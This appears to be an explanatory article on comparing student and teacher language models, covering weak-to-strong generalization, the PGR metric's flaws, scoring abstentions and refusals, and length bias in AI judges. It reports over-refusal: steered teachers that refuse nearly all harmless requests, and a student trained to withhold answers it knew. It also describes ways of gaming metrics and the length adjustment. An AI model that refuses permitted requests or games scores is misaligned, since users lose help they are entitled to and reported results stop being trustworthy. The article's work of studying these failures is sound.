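Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual way of comparing a student with the same model trained on correct labels. They used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This was the teacher.
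2. The teacher labelled a separate part of the data, and they fine-tuned a larger model on its labels. This was the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, expresses the student's score as a position between the other two:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher)

A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. The results differed greatly between the three kinds of task:

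| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | a yes-or-no answer about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | above 20% even for the widest gaps in size; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | the best next move | near 0 with the smallest teachers; above 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modelling | which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | about 10%; almost never above 20% |

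With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, ordinary training typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. A modified training objective, the confidence loss, raised this to nearly 80%. It encourages the student to trust itself when it disagrees with the teacher:

training target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. The rounding rule counted exactly half of each batch as "yes", because the datasets contained equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. A supervisor who lacks the correct labels may not know the proportion of each answer. Burns and colleagues found that this balancing usually had little effect but mattered in a few settings.

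No method worked on every task. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. The reward modelling result matters most for alignment, because developers train assistants to produce replies that score highly on a reward model. Further training to predict the text of the replies, without the human preferences, raised PGR in reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points, which left most of the gap unclosed.

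Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be too easy in two ways. The first, which they call pretraining leakage, is that the students had probably read human-written text similar to the tasks, whereas a future model may have superhuman knowledge without having read any such examples. The second, imitation saliency, is that a model that has read vast amounts of human writing may find human errors easy to copy, whereas GPT-4 had no particular reason to have learned the errors small models make.

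"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested the effects of both pretraining leakage and easy imitation. To avoid leakage, it used image models that had seen no category labels in pretraining, and the students still beat their teacher. To make imitation easy, it added the teacher's answer to every question in the language tasks. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The main results therefore depend heavily on the teacher's errors being hard for the student to predict.

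Burns and colleagues also disclose that they checked students against the correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the resulting bias, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that work. Such access can make a substantial difference. In one of their analyses, stopping training when the student did best on the correct labels raised PGR on the language tasks by about 10 percentage points, compared with a stopping rule that used only the teacher's labels. They do not count stopping this way as a valid method.

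#### What the students could do before training

Burns and colleagues also tried prompting on seven of the language tasks. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Prompting with five examples labelled by the weak teacher matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. For these models, much of the gain credited to weak supervision under PGR needed only five labels. The team suspects that pretraining leakage helps prompting even more than it helps fine-tuning, so prompting might do less well on a truly new task.

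In the chess results, some strong students with much weaker teachers scored lower than they had before any training. Such a student can still beat its teacher and have a positive PGR, even though the training made it worse.

#### How much the students copied

A perfect student would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is right. The students agreed more often than that, so they must have copied some errors. Readers of the paper later argued on a forum about how many. One of them estimated from its charts that a typical weak teacher was right on 60% of questions. The student agreed with it on about 90% of those and about 70% of the rest. On yes-or-no questions, agreeing with a wrong teacher means being wrong, so the student's errors were:

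- 10% of 60% = 6% of all questions, where it missed something the teacher got right
- 70% of 40% = 28% of all questions, where it gave the teacher's wrong answer

On this reading, copying caused 28 of the student's 34 points of error. Another reader replied that two models can fail on the same question simply because it is hard. The right comparison is with the strong ceiling, which is the same model trained on correct labels. If that model still missed 40% of the questions that the teacher got wrong, 16 of the 28 points would remain without any copying, and the teacher's influence would account for the other 12.

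The second reader is right about the method, and the charts don't show the ceiling model's errors on those questions. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did. But when the prompt included the teacher's answer, students copied almost everything, so the trend may not hold for teachers whose errors are easy to predict.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. When Burns and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as a weak teacher's, students trained on them became substantially more accurate than the labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared labels that a model had produced without human supervision with randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy. The model's labels always worked better, perhaps because they fitted its understanding of the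 task.

#### Replication

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its teacher on the other 21.

The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the evidence for an average benefit was weak (p = 0.135 in a one-sided test). This is consistent with the original finding, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit at these model sizes. None of the group's other changes, including retraining on the student's own labels and removing suspicious ones, helped consistently. The replication strongly supports the claim that students can beat weak teachers on language tasks, but it doesn't confirm the result of nearly 80%.

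### How PGR misleads

PGR is unreliable when the teacher's and ceiling's scores are close together. Suppose the teacher scores 70, the ceiling 72 and the student 71.5. PGR is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which is high for a gain of 1.5 points. PGR drops to 0.5 if the teacher's true score is 71, and rises to 1.5 if the ceiling's true score is 71. Errors of this size are common. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

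The formula also leaves out the untrained student. Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student 69 before training and 70 after, and the ceiling is 75. PGR is 10 / 15 = 0.67, but nine of the student's ten points over the teacher predate the supervision. Counting from the untrained student gives a very different figure:

(70 − 69) / (75 − 69) = 0.17

A better student can even have a lower PGR. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, one teacher with an accuracy of 56.6% taught two students:

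| Student | Accuracy | Strong ceiling | Gain over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

The ViT student is more accurate and gained more, but its PGR is lower because training on correct labels would have raised its accuracy much further. PGR measures how much of a model's potential improvement the supervision produced, so it can't rank students with different ceilings.

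The ceiling depends on how developers train it. With correct labels on a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 82% by fine-tuning the whole model, but 72% by training only a linear classifier on top of it. A student at 71% with a teacher at 68% would have a PGR of 0.21 against the higher ceiling and 0.75 against the lower. Developers should therefore train the ceiling model with any step that helps the student. In their reward-modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues gave the students and the ceiling model the same extra training on the text of the replies.

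Averages across tasks can hide large differences. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) applied the confidence loss to three question-answering datasets. With GPT-2 as the teacher, PGR was 61% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and −11% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The negative value means the student did worse than its teacher. With Qwen-1.8B as the teacher, PGR on BoolQ was 33%.

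In these experiments the teacher learned from correct labels, so a developer with a limited supply of them could skip the teacher and train the strong model on them directly. PGR ignores this option. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds the outperforming ratio, which compares the error of the directly trained model with that of the student. If the ratio is below 1, direct training gives the better model and takes fewer resources, which can happen even when the student recovers most of the gap to the ceiling.

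### An unlike comparison: the spacecraft hinge

In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in a simulated hinge of the kind that unfolds solar arrays and antennas. Eleven larger models served as teachers by writing explanations of correct diagnoses. The team also ran a probe on nine of the teachers to measure how well each could diagnose the faults on its own. Scores run from 0 to 1, and missed faults and false alarms both lower the score.

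Eight of the nine students scored higher than their teacher did in the probe. The best student reached 0.780, while its teacher scored 0.503. Sun and colleagues warn that the comparison is "not like-for-like". The students had also trained on 2,400 records with correct labels, while the teachers had no solved examples in the probe. The teachers could see the correct diagnoses when they wrote the explanations, so the explanations gave the students information that the teachers lacked in the probe. The probe also covered only 100 to 150 test records, compared with 800 for the students.

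The team retrained two of the students without the 2,400 records that had only labels. One student's score fell from 0.767 to 0.375, below its teacher's 0.422, and the other's fell from 0.673 to 0.271, below its teacher's 0.375. The missing labels may not be the only cause of the drop, because removing those records also cut the training data severalfold.

The same small model scored 0.868 when trained on correct labels for all 8,000 records, without explanations. That is well above the best student's score, but that student was trained on correct labels for at most about 4,400 records (2,400 with labels alone and 2,044 with explanations). To find out whether the explanations improved the diagnoses at all, the team would need to train the model on the same records and labels as a student, without the explanations.

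## Scoring refusals and "I don't know"

Even when a student and teacher get the same questions under the same conditions, either may decline to answer some, so the test needs a rule for scoring missing answers. A model abstains when it declines because it is uncertain, and refuses when it declines because a request seems harmful. Knowledge tests often give abstentions the same zero as wrong answers, which favours a model that guesses. Many safety tests count every refusal as a success, so a model that refuses too much has an advantage.

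### One set of answers, two winners

Suppose a teacher and its student answer the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60 | 10 | 30 | 86% |
| Student | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66% |

The student scores higher on accuracy, 66 to 60, because it guesses where the teacher abstains, and accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention. The teacher leads in the last column, but a model could score 100% there by answering one easy question and skipping the other 99.

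A penalty for wrong answers makes the trade-off explicit. If each wrong answer costs *p* points and an abstention earns nothing:

score = right answers − *p* × wrong answers

The teacher scores 60 − 10*p* and the student 66 − 34*p*. They tie at *p* = 0.25, and the teacher scores higher at any larger penalty.

Choosing a penalty also means choosing how sure a model should be before it answers. An answer with probability *c* of being right earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*p* on average, so answering beats abstaining only when *c* is above *p* / (1 + *p*):

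| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above this chance of being right | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 66 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 0.33 | 25% | 56.7 | 54.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 32 |
| 3 | 75% | 30 | −36 |

The student is therefore better only for people who would want an answer even if it had less than a 20% chance of being right. The third row is equivalent to the AMC exams' rule that a blank earns a quarter as much as a correct answer. The right penalty depends on the use, so a developer should report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can calculate the score at any penalty.

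The prompt should state the penalty too, because otherwise a model may answer as if it were scored on plain accuracy, where abstaining earns nothing. In their AMC test, Abdin and colleagues told each model how many points each outcome was worth and accepted "blank" as an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that grading rewards guessing when it gives no credit for abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) applied the idea to training with a three-level reward, which reduced made-up answers.

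Scoring with a penalty measures how useful the answers are, but showing that the student has more knowledge than its teacher requires a forced-answer test, in which both models must answer every question. If the teacher correctly answers 12 of the 30 questions it had abstained on, it leads 72 to 66, and the student's earlier lead in accuracy came entirely from guessing more often.

One can also match the abstention rates by removing the student's 30 least certain answers. If 10 of those were right, the student keeps 56 right and 14 wrong answers, for an accuracy of 80% against the teacher's 86%. If only 5 were right, it keeps 61 right and 9 wrong, for an accuracy of 87%, slightly above the teacher's. Matching therefore tests how well each model's certainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

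### Phi-4's falling score on SimpleQA

Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, partly because its developers had trained it to abstain. Before that training, it almost never said it didn't know. It would make up a plausible answer when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player.

Abdin and colleagues ran the model several times on each trivia question to estimate how often it answered correctly. They then trained it to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right and an admission of ignorance, written by GPT-4o, to questions it usually got wrong. GPT-4o also wrote impossible versions of the questions, which were always paired with an admission of ignorance. A later stage of training ranked correct answers highest, then admissions of ignorance, then wrong answers.

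SimpleQA's F1 score averages two shares, using the harmonic mean: the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of its attempts that are right. This simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses and gets 6 of 100 questions right. After training, it abstains on 94, gets 3 right and gets 3 wrong. It now gives three fewer correct answers, some of which had been lucky guesses, and 91 fewer wrong ones. Yet its F1 falls from 12/200, or 6%, to 6/106, or 5.66%. Under the penalty formula, the trained model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than 0.033 points.

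Under this formula, the problem is worst for weak models, because one more answer raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F1 of 6% gains from any guess with more than a 3% chance of being right, while GPT-4o, at 39.4%, needs a chance of about 20%.

Phi-4's F1 score fell from 3.7 after the first stage of fine-tuning to 3.0 in the finished model, while the share of questions it left unanswered grew. Its developers consider the final behaviour better and say they chose it over a higher score. They may well be right, but F1 alone can't confirm it. On 100 questions, a model with 3 right and 97 wrong answers scores 3.0, and so does one with about 1.5 right, none wrong and the rest unanswered. Even after this training, phi-4 sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible but unfamiliar name.

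### A student that withheld answers it knew

Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain too often. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Across 814 reinforcement learning runs, they varied the grader that supplied the reward. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering raised the expected reward only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others.

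The graders included an answer key, the much stronger model Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five AI judges of roughly the students' size, which estimated the probability that an answer was correct without access to the correct answers. With a threshold of 50%, Qwen3.5-9B accepted many wrong answers, and its students learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. For Llama's answers, that threshold was about 98%, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a 96% chance of being correct.

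To see what the students had learned, the researchers tested them on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day capitals. After training with the strict judge, it abstained on 98% of the former-state capitals it had known and on 1% of the present-day ones.

Yue and Vance then blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases, so the model had to give its best answer. It named 94% of the withheld capitals correctly. The training had changed whether the model answered but left its ability to name these capitals almost intact.

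#### Why the usual scores missed it

The next table shows Llama's results on new factual questions about well-known subjects, taken from the PopQA dataset. The reward uses the true answers and runs from 0 to 100.

| Grader during training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answers | Reward | Known former-state capitals withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 88% | 83.7 | 2% |
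| Qwen judge, 50% threshold | 81% | 18% | 1% | 82% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 68% | 6% | 26% | 92% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepting half of the answers | 50% | 2% | 48% | 96% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 38% | 0.4% | 61% | 99% | 69.0 | 98% |

A developer who looked only at how often the model is right when it answers would choose the last row, where the loss is greatest. The middle row is even more tempting because it has a third as many wrong answers as the row above and almost the same reward, but the student withholds 42% of the former-state capitals it knew. That figure averages five runs, which ranged from 10% to 68%, so a single run could easily be misleading.

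Very few training examples caused the loss. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strictest version of the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test the cause, Yue and Vance kept the judge's rejections from the middle row and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama withheld 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall abstention rate was slightly lower when they were rejected, at 6% compared with 8%. With a stricter grader, Llama withheld 85% after only four of the 12 were rejected.

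The category was too small to affect the totals much. Only 11 of the 750 regular test questions asked for former-state capitals that Llama knew. Withholding all 11 answers lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and reward by 0.7. In this experiment, the reward scored by the answer key was 2.7 points lower with the twelve answers rejected, but one couldn't tell from that figure that a category was missing.

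Comparing students with matched abstention rates did not reveal the loss either. The control students were trained with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random. At equal abstention rates, students of the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions and the control students withheld 26.6, but the judges' students withheld more of their answers on the subjects where their judge was strictest.

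The students also withheld more answers than their teachers marked as doubtful. Llama withheld between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted, depending on which judge taught it. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges marked the same answers as doubtful. Students taught by the vote withheld 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the category.

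#### What the students had gained

Training with the answer key raised the Qwen student's reward on PopQA from 65.3 to 71.4, but the forced-answer test showed almost no gain in knowledge. On that test, students of the three best-informed graders (the answer key, Sonnet and a judge that could see the correct answer) stayed within half a point of the untrained model's accuracy, excluding a few runs that abstained on nearly everything.

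Yue and Vance also compared each student with the same model before training, at the same abstention rate. They sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and made it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed. Students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Sonnet's students scored 0.3 points above it, and students of the judge that had the correct answers scored 1.0 above, but neither lead was statistically distinguishable from zero. Training had mostly taught the students to use confidence they already had, with one attempt instead of 32. That saves a lot of computing, but a developer would be wrong to report it as new knowledge.

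This suggested a grader that needs no judge. The researchers sampled 32 answers per question from the student before training, then rewarded it for giving the answer that at least 20 samples agreed on, or for abstaining if no answer reached 20. Students trained this way came within 0.2 points, on average, of those trained with the answer key, and they withheld only about one in ten of the former-state capitals they knew. The method did 3.4 points worse with Qwen on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Qwen was overconfident there, and its answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. Setting the cut-off well therefore requires some questions with known answers.

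Forcing a model to answer can also show that it has lost knowledge. On NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into Google, more than a third of the correct answers didn't match the answer key's wording and so counted as wrong. In four of the six Qwen runs trained on it, the student ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. That scores 50 under the reward rule, only slightly less than the untrained model's 50.7. When forced to answer, these four students were right on 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model, and almost half of their forced attempts produced no answer.

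#### Looking for lost categories

A second category disappeared in the same way. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama students trained with the strict judges withheld 83% of the answers they had been sure of and right about. Students trained with equally strict random rejections withheld 42%, and students trained with the answer key withheld 3%.

Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, the developer collect the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, have the judge score them, and count the judge's rejections by type of question. After training, the developer should break down abstentions in the same way. The categories have to be fine enough, though. Among ten types of question in PopQA, questions about capitals had the lowest overall rejection rate, 18%, because most concerned familiar countries, so a breakdown by type alone would have made capitals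 look like the safest subject.

The evidence comes from small models, short factual questions and two to six runs per condition. The researchers wrote their list of states after noticing that judges rejected such answers, but before they ran any model on it. In the one task they tried about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category. So it is still unknown whether a judge's rejections can remove whole subjects from a model's safety behaviour in this way.

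### Safety tests that reward refusing everything

If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) built a teacher that was almost exactly such a model. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, extracted a pattern associated with refusing, and added it to the activity at every step. The student, an unmodified copy of the model, was trained on 100 harmful requests to bring its probabilities for only 50 words or word fragments, such as "sorry" and "illegal", closer to the teacher's.

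The researchers ran four models through this process. In the table, "harmful" is the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply, averaged over seven tests, and "harmless" is the share of 805 ordinary instructions that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Harmful: teacher | Harmful: student | Harmful: before training | Harmless: teacher | Harmless: student | Harmless: before training |
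|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.07% | 0.91% | 2.87% | 98.4% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00% | 1.48% | 4.59% | 96.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00% | 4.06% | 5.26% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00% | 3.54% | 3.75% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

When only harmful requests are scored, the teacher beats the student every time. But the teachers also refuse nearly all harmless requests. One teacher, asked who Larry Page is, replied that it could not help with hacking or fraud. When harmless requests are scored too, the students do far better than their teachers. They learned to refuse harmful requests more often without copying the teachers' over-refusal.

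Beating a teacher that refuses everything is easy, so the untrained model is the more informative comparison. For Qwen3-4B, unsafe replies fell by 2.0 points while refusals of harmless requests rose by 1.7. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error matters. Llama-3-8B did not refuse more harmless requests, but its unsafe replies fell by only 0.2 points, so it had learned little from its teacher. Some replies counted as over-refusals may also not have been refusals. Li and colleagues detected the students' refusals by searching for phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical", which the training may have made more common.

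Ordinary instructions are also an easy test of over-refusal. Harder tests like XSTest and OR-Bench include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used both to test ALIGNBEAM, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and steers the first words of its replies with the predictions of a small safety-trained model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised refusals of the harmful requests in AdvBench from 17.5% to 94.4%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set from 11.0% to 22.3%. Chawla et al. attribute the second increase to the safety-trained model's own tendency to refuse too much, so here the fault did carry over to the model it steered.

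Chawla and colleagues argue that their method strikes a substantially better balance than LlamaGuard, a model that screens requests for harmful content. Out of every 100 harmful requests, LlamaGuard refuses 5 more than their method does on AdvBench and about 19 more on HarmBench. It also refuses about 12 more out of every 100 harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set. Which is better depends on how serious each kind of error is and on the mix of requests. A service that receives a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one has more reason to accept some missed refusals, unless a single harmful reply could do great damage. A developer who claims that a student is safer than its teacher should therefore report both error rates and state the weights used in any combined score.

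Refusals also need a breakdown by subject. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models' answers to survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa with the answers of people who live there. Over three successive stages of training, OLMo-32B refused 9%, 19% and then 36% of the sensitive questions. The accuracy of the answers it did give was 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring only the answers would have shown no change between the last two stages, even though refusals almost doubled. Across the models, answers about Palestine were the most accurate, but questions about it also drew the most refusals (35%).

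Zahraei and colleagues estimated what the models would have answered by looking at the probabilities each model gave to the survey's answer options just as it began to refuse. On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers agreed with the human replies slightly better than the models' open answers did (0.718 against 0.690). The difference suggests that the models had knowledge that their open answers didn't show, but it is small and based on only 29 questions. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the average difference disappeared.

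### Deciding what counts as a refusal

All of these rates depend on a program or an AI judge that labels each reply, and the labels can be wrong in ways that favour one model. Zahraei and colleagues used a small language model to detect refusals. Three people checked 500 of the replies it had labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer. In a typical case, the model being tested said it had no specific data and then estimated "3".

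Correcting such labels across all the replies only slightly narrowed the average gap between refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, from 7.3 to 6.2 points. For one wordy model, FANAR-1.9B, the gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points. Comparing a student with its teacher involves only two models, so a labeling error that hardly changes an average over 26 models could account for the whole result.

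Incoherent text causes the opposite error, because a judge that looks for harmful content will rate gibberish as safe. Chawla and colleagues found that the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B used a recognisable refusal phrase in 16.9% of its replies to harmful requests, but the tests' own judges rated 49.1% as safe. They attributed the difference to incoherent or repetitive replies. A student model could likewise score higher on a safety test because training has damaged its ability to write.

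The size of ALIGNBEAM's benefit also depends on which measure is used. Weighted by number of requests, the published AdvBench and HarmBench scores show the share of responses with refusal phrases rising from 16.9% to about 91%, a gain of 74 points, and the share that judges rate as safe rising from 49.1% to about 97%, a gain of 48 points. Chawla and colleagues call the gain in refusal phrases a lower bound on the true safety gain, but here it is larger than the gain in judged safety. The 74-point figure suits a claim that the model now declines harmful requests clearly, and the 48-point figure suits a claim that it now produces less harmful text.

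Searching for refusal phrases can both overcount and undercount safe replies. With a short steering period, one mathematics model in the same experiments began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, which the search would count as a success. Another variant of the method steered replies toward safety without using any of the listed phrases, so the search missed its successes.

Many of these errors come from forcing every reply into one of two categories. Using five labels would avoid them: clear refusal, full answer, answer with disclaimers, refusal followed by an answer, and incoherent text. People should then check a sample of the labels for the student and the teacher separately, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The sample should include replies labelled as answers as well as refusals. Zahraei and colleagues checked 500 replies that had all been labelled as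 refusals, so they could not tell how many real refusals the detector had missed.

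## Separating quality from length, format and style

An answer's score depends on more than its content. People reward replies that sound confident and well organised, AI judges often reward length, and an answer-checking program gives credit only for answers it can find in the text. A student can learn such features from a few examples, because a habit like writing lists works on every question, but it has to learn each fact separately. In experiments by Yue and Vance, for instance, a grader that rewarded long answers made students write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

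### Copying a teacher's style

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (words or word fragments) of such data. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They rated about 70% of the students' replies as equal or better. That figure suggests rough parity, but because it includes ties, it doesn't show that the students were ahead.

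Tests with known answers gave a different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before training | Trained on general ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both students worse at factual questions. Training on about 6,000 targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and its teacher. ChatGPT's answers could therefore improve a student's factual accuracy, but only when the training material focused on factual questions.

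The general conversations mostly taught style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and a second reply from ChatGPT 83%. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student copied ChatGPT's opening overview, list of differences and closing summary, but its explanation was completely wrong. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers', so an AI judge would not have exposed the problem.

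The students were small by today's standards, and the study does not show that distillation in general teaches only style. For some properties, style is part of what a developer wants. For example, Gudibande and colleagues found that their students wrote less toxic text as they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. But a claim about honesty or knowledge needs a test that gives no credit for confident wrong answers.

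### Chatbots against physicians and advice columnists

A well-known 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues used human experts as the standard. They took 195 patients' questions and physicians' replies from a public forum, had ChatGPT answer the same questions, and asked health professionals to compare the replies. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's replies in 78.6% of 585 judgments. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. The middle half of ChatGPT's replies ran from 168 to 245 words, compared with 17 to 62 for the physicians', so the lengths hardly overlapped.

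Howe and colleagues showed 404 people a personal dilemma with one answer from a professional advice columnist and another from ChatGPT. Participants rated ChatGPT's answer as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and as better overall. Extra length helps completeness almost by definition, so the completeness rating is weak evidence of which adviser has better judgment.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports a later replication of the physician result, in which a large sample of online participants also rated chatbot replies as more empathetic and of higher quality. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, encouragement to follow up and medical information, and they seemed less hurried. Some of that is useful content that makes a reply longer. Participants also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of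 who wrote them, so raters' beliefs about the source can shift the score too.

In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, forum replies tagged as coming from physicians scored significantly worse than replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine of ten qualities, the exception being the use of references. But short, unpaid forum replies are a weak standard for what physicians can do. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on real questions about medication, although their median answer had 77 words and the chatbot's had 186. Longer answers therefore don't always win. However, the evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in at least 98.6% of cases, and knowing the source may have helped the physicians.

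### Adjusting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval is a test in which an AI judge compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' replies had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's existing verdicts:

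log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(*d* / *s*) + instruction term

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions suiting one model better than the other. In the middle term, *d* is how much longer the tested model's reply is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model vary with length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less.

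After fitting the regression, they set *d* to zero for every instruction, leave the other terms as they are, and average the predicted chances of winning. Suppose a student's model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0, and the student's replies are one standard deviation longer than the teacher's, which serves as the baseline:

- With the length difference, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, a win rate of 59%.
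- Without it, the log-odds are −0.4, a win rate of 40%.

The student appears to beat its teacher, but the regression predicts that it would lose at equal length. Doubling the difference in length would raise the unadjusted win rate to only 64%.

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily wordiness could change the scores by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary prompts.

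| Model and type of win rate | Concise prompt | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, unadjusted | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, unadjusted | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1, unadjusted | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt made GPT-4 Turbo beat itself by 64 to 36. Adjusting for length removed nearly all of that lead and almost all of the effect for Mixtral, but much of the effect remained for Claude 2.1. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies, from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models in common the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

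A developer can also game the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's replies to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the bad replies were all short, the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The doctored replies had an unadjusted win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted one of 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. The adjustment also doesn't remove other biases, such as a judge's preference for related models.

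### When the extra length is useful

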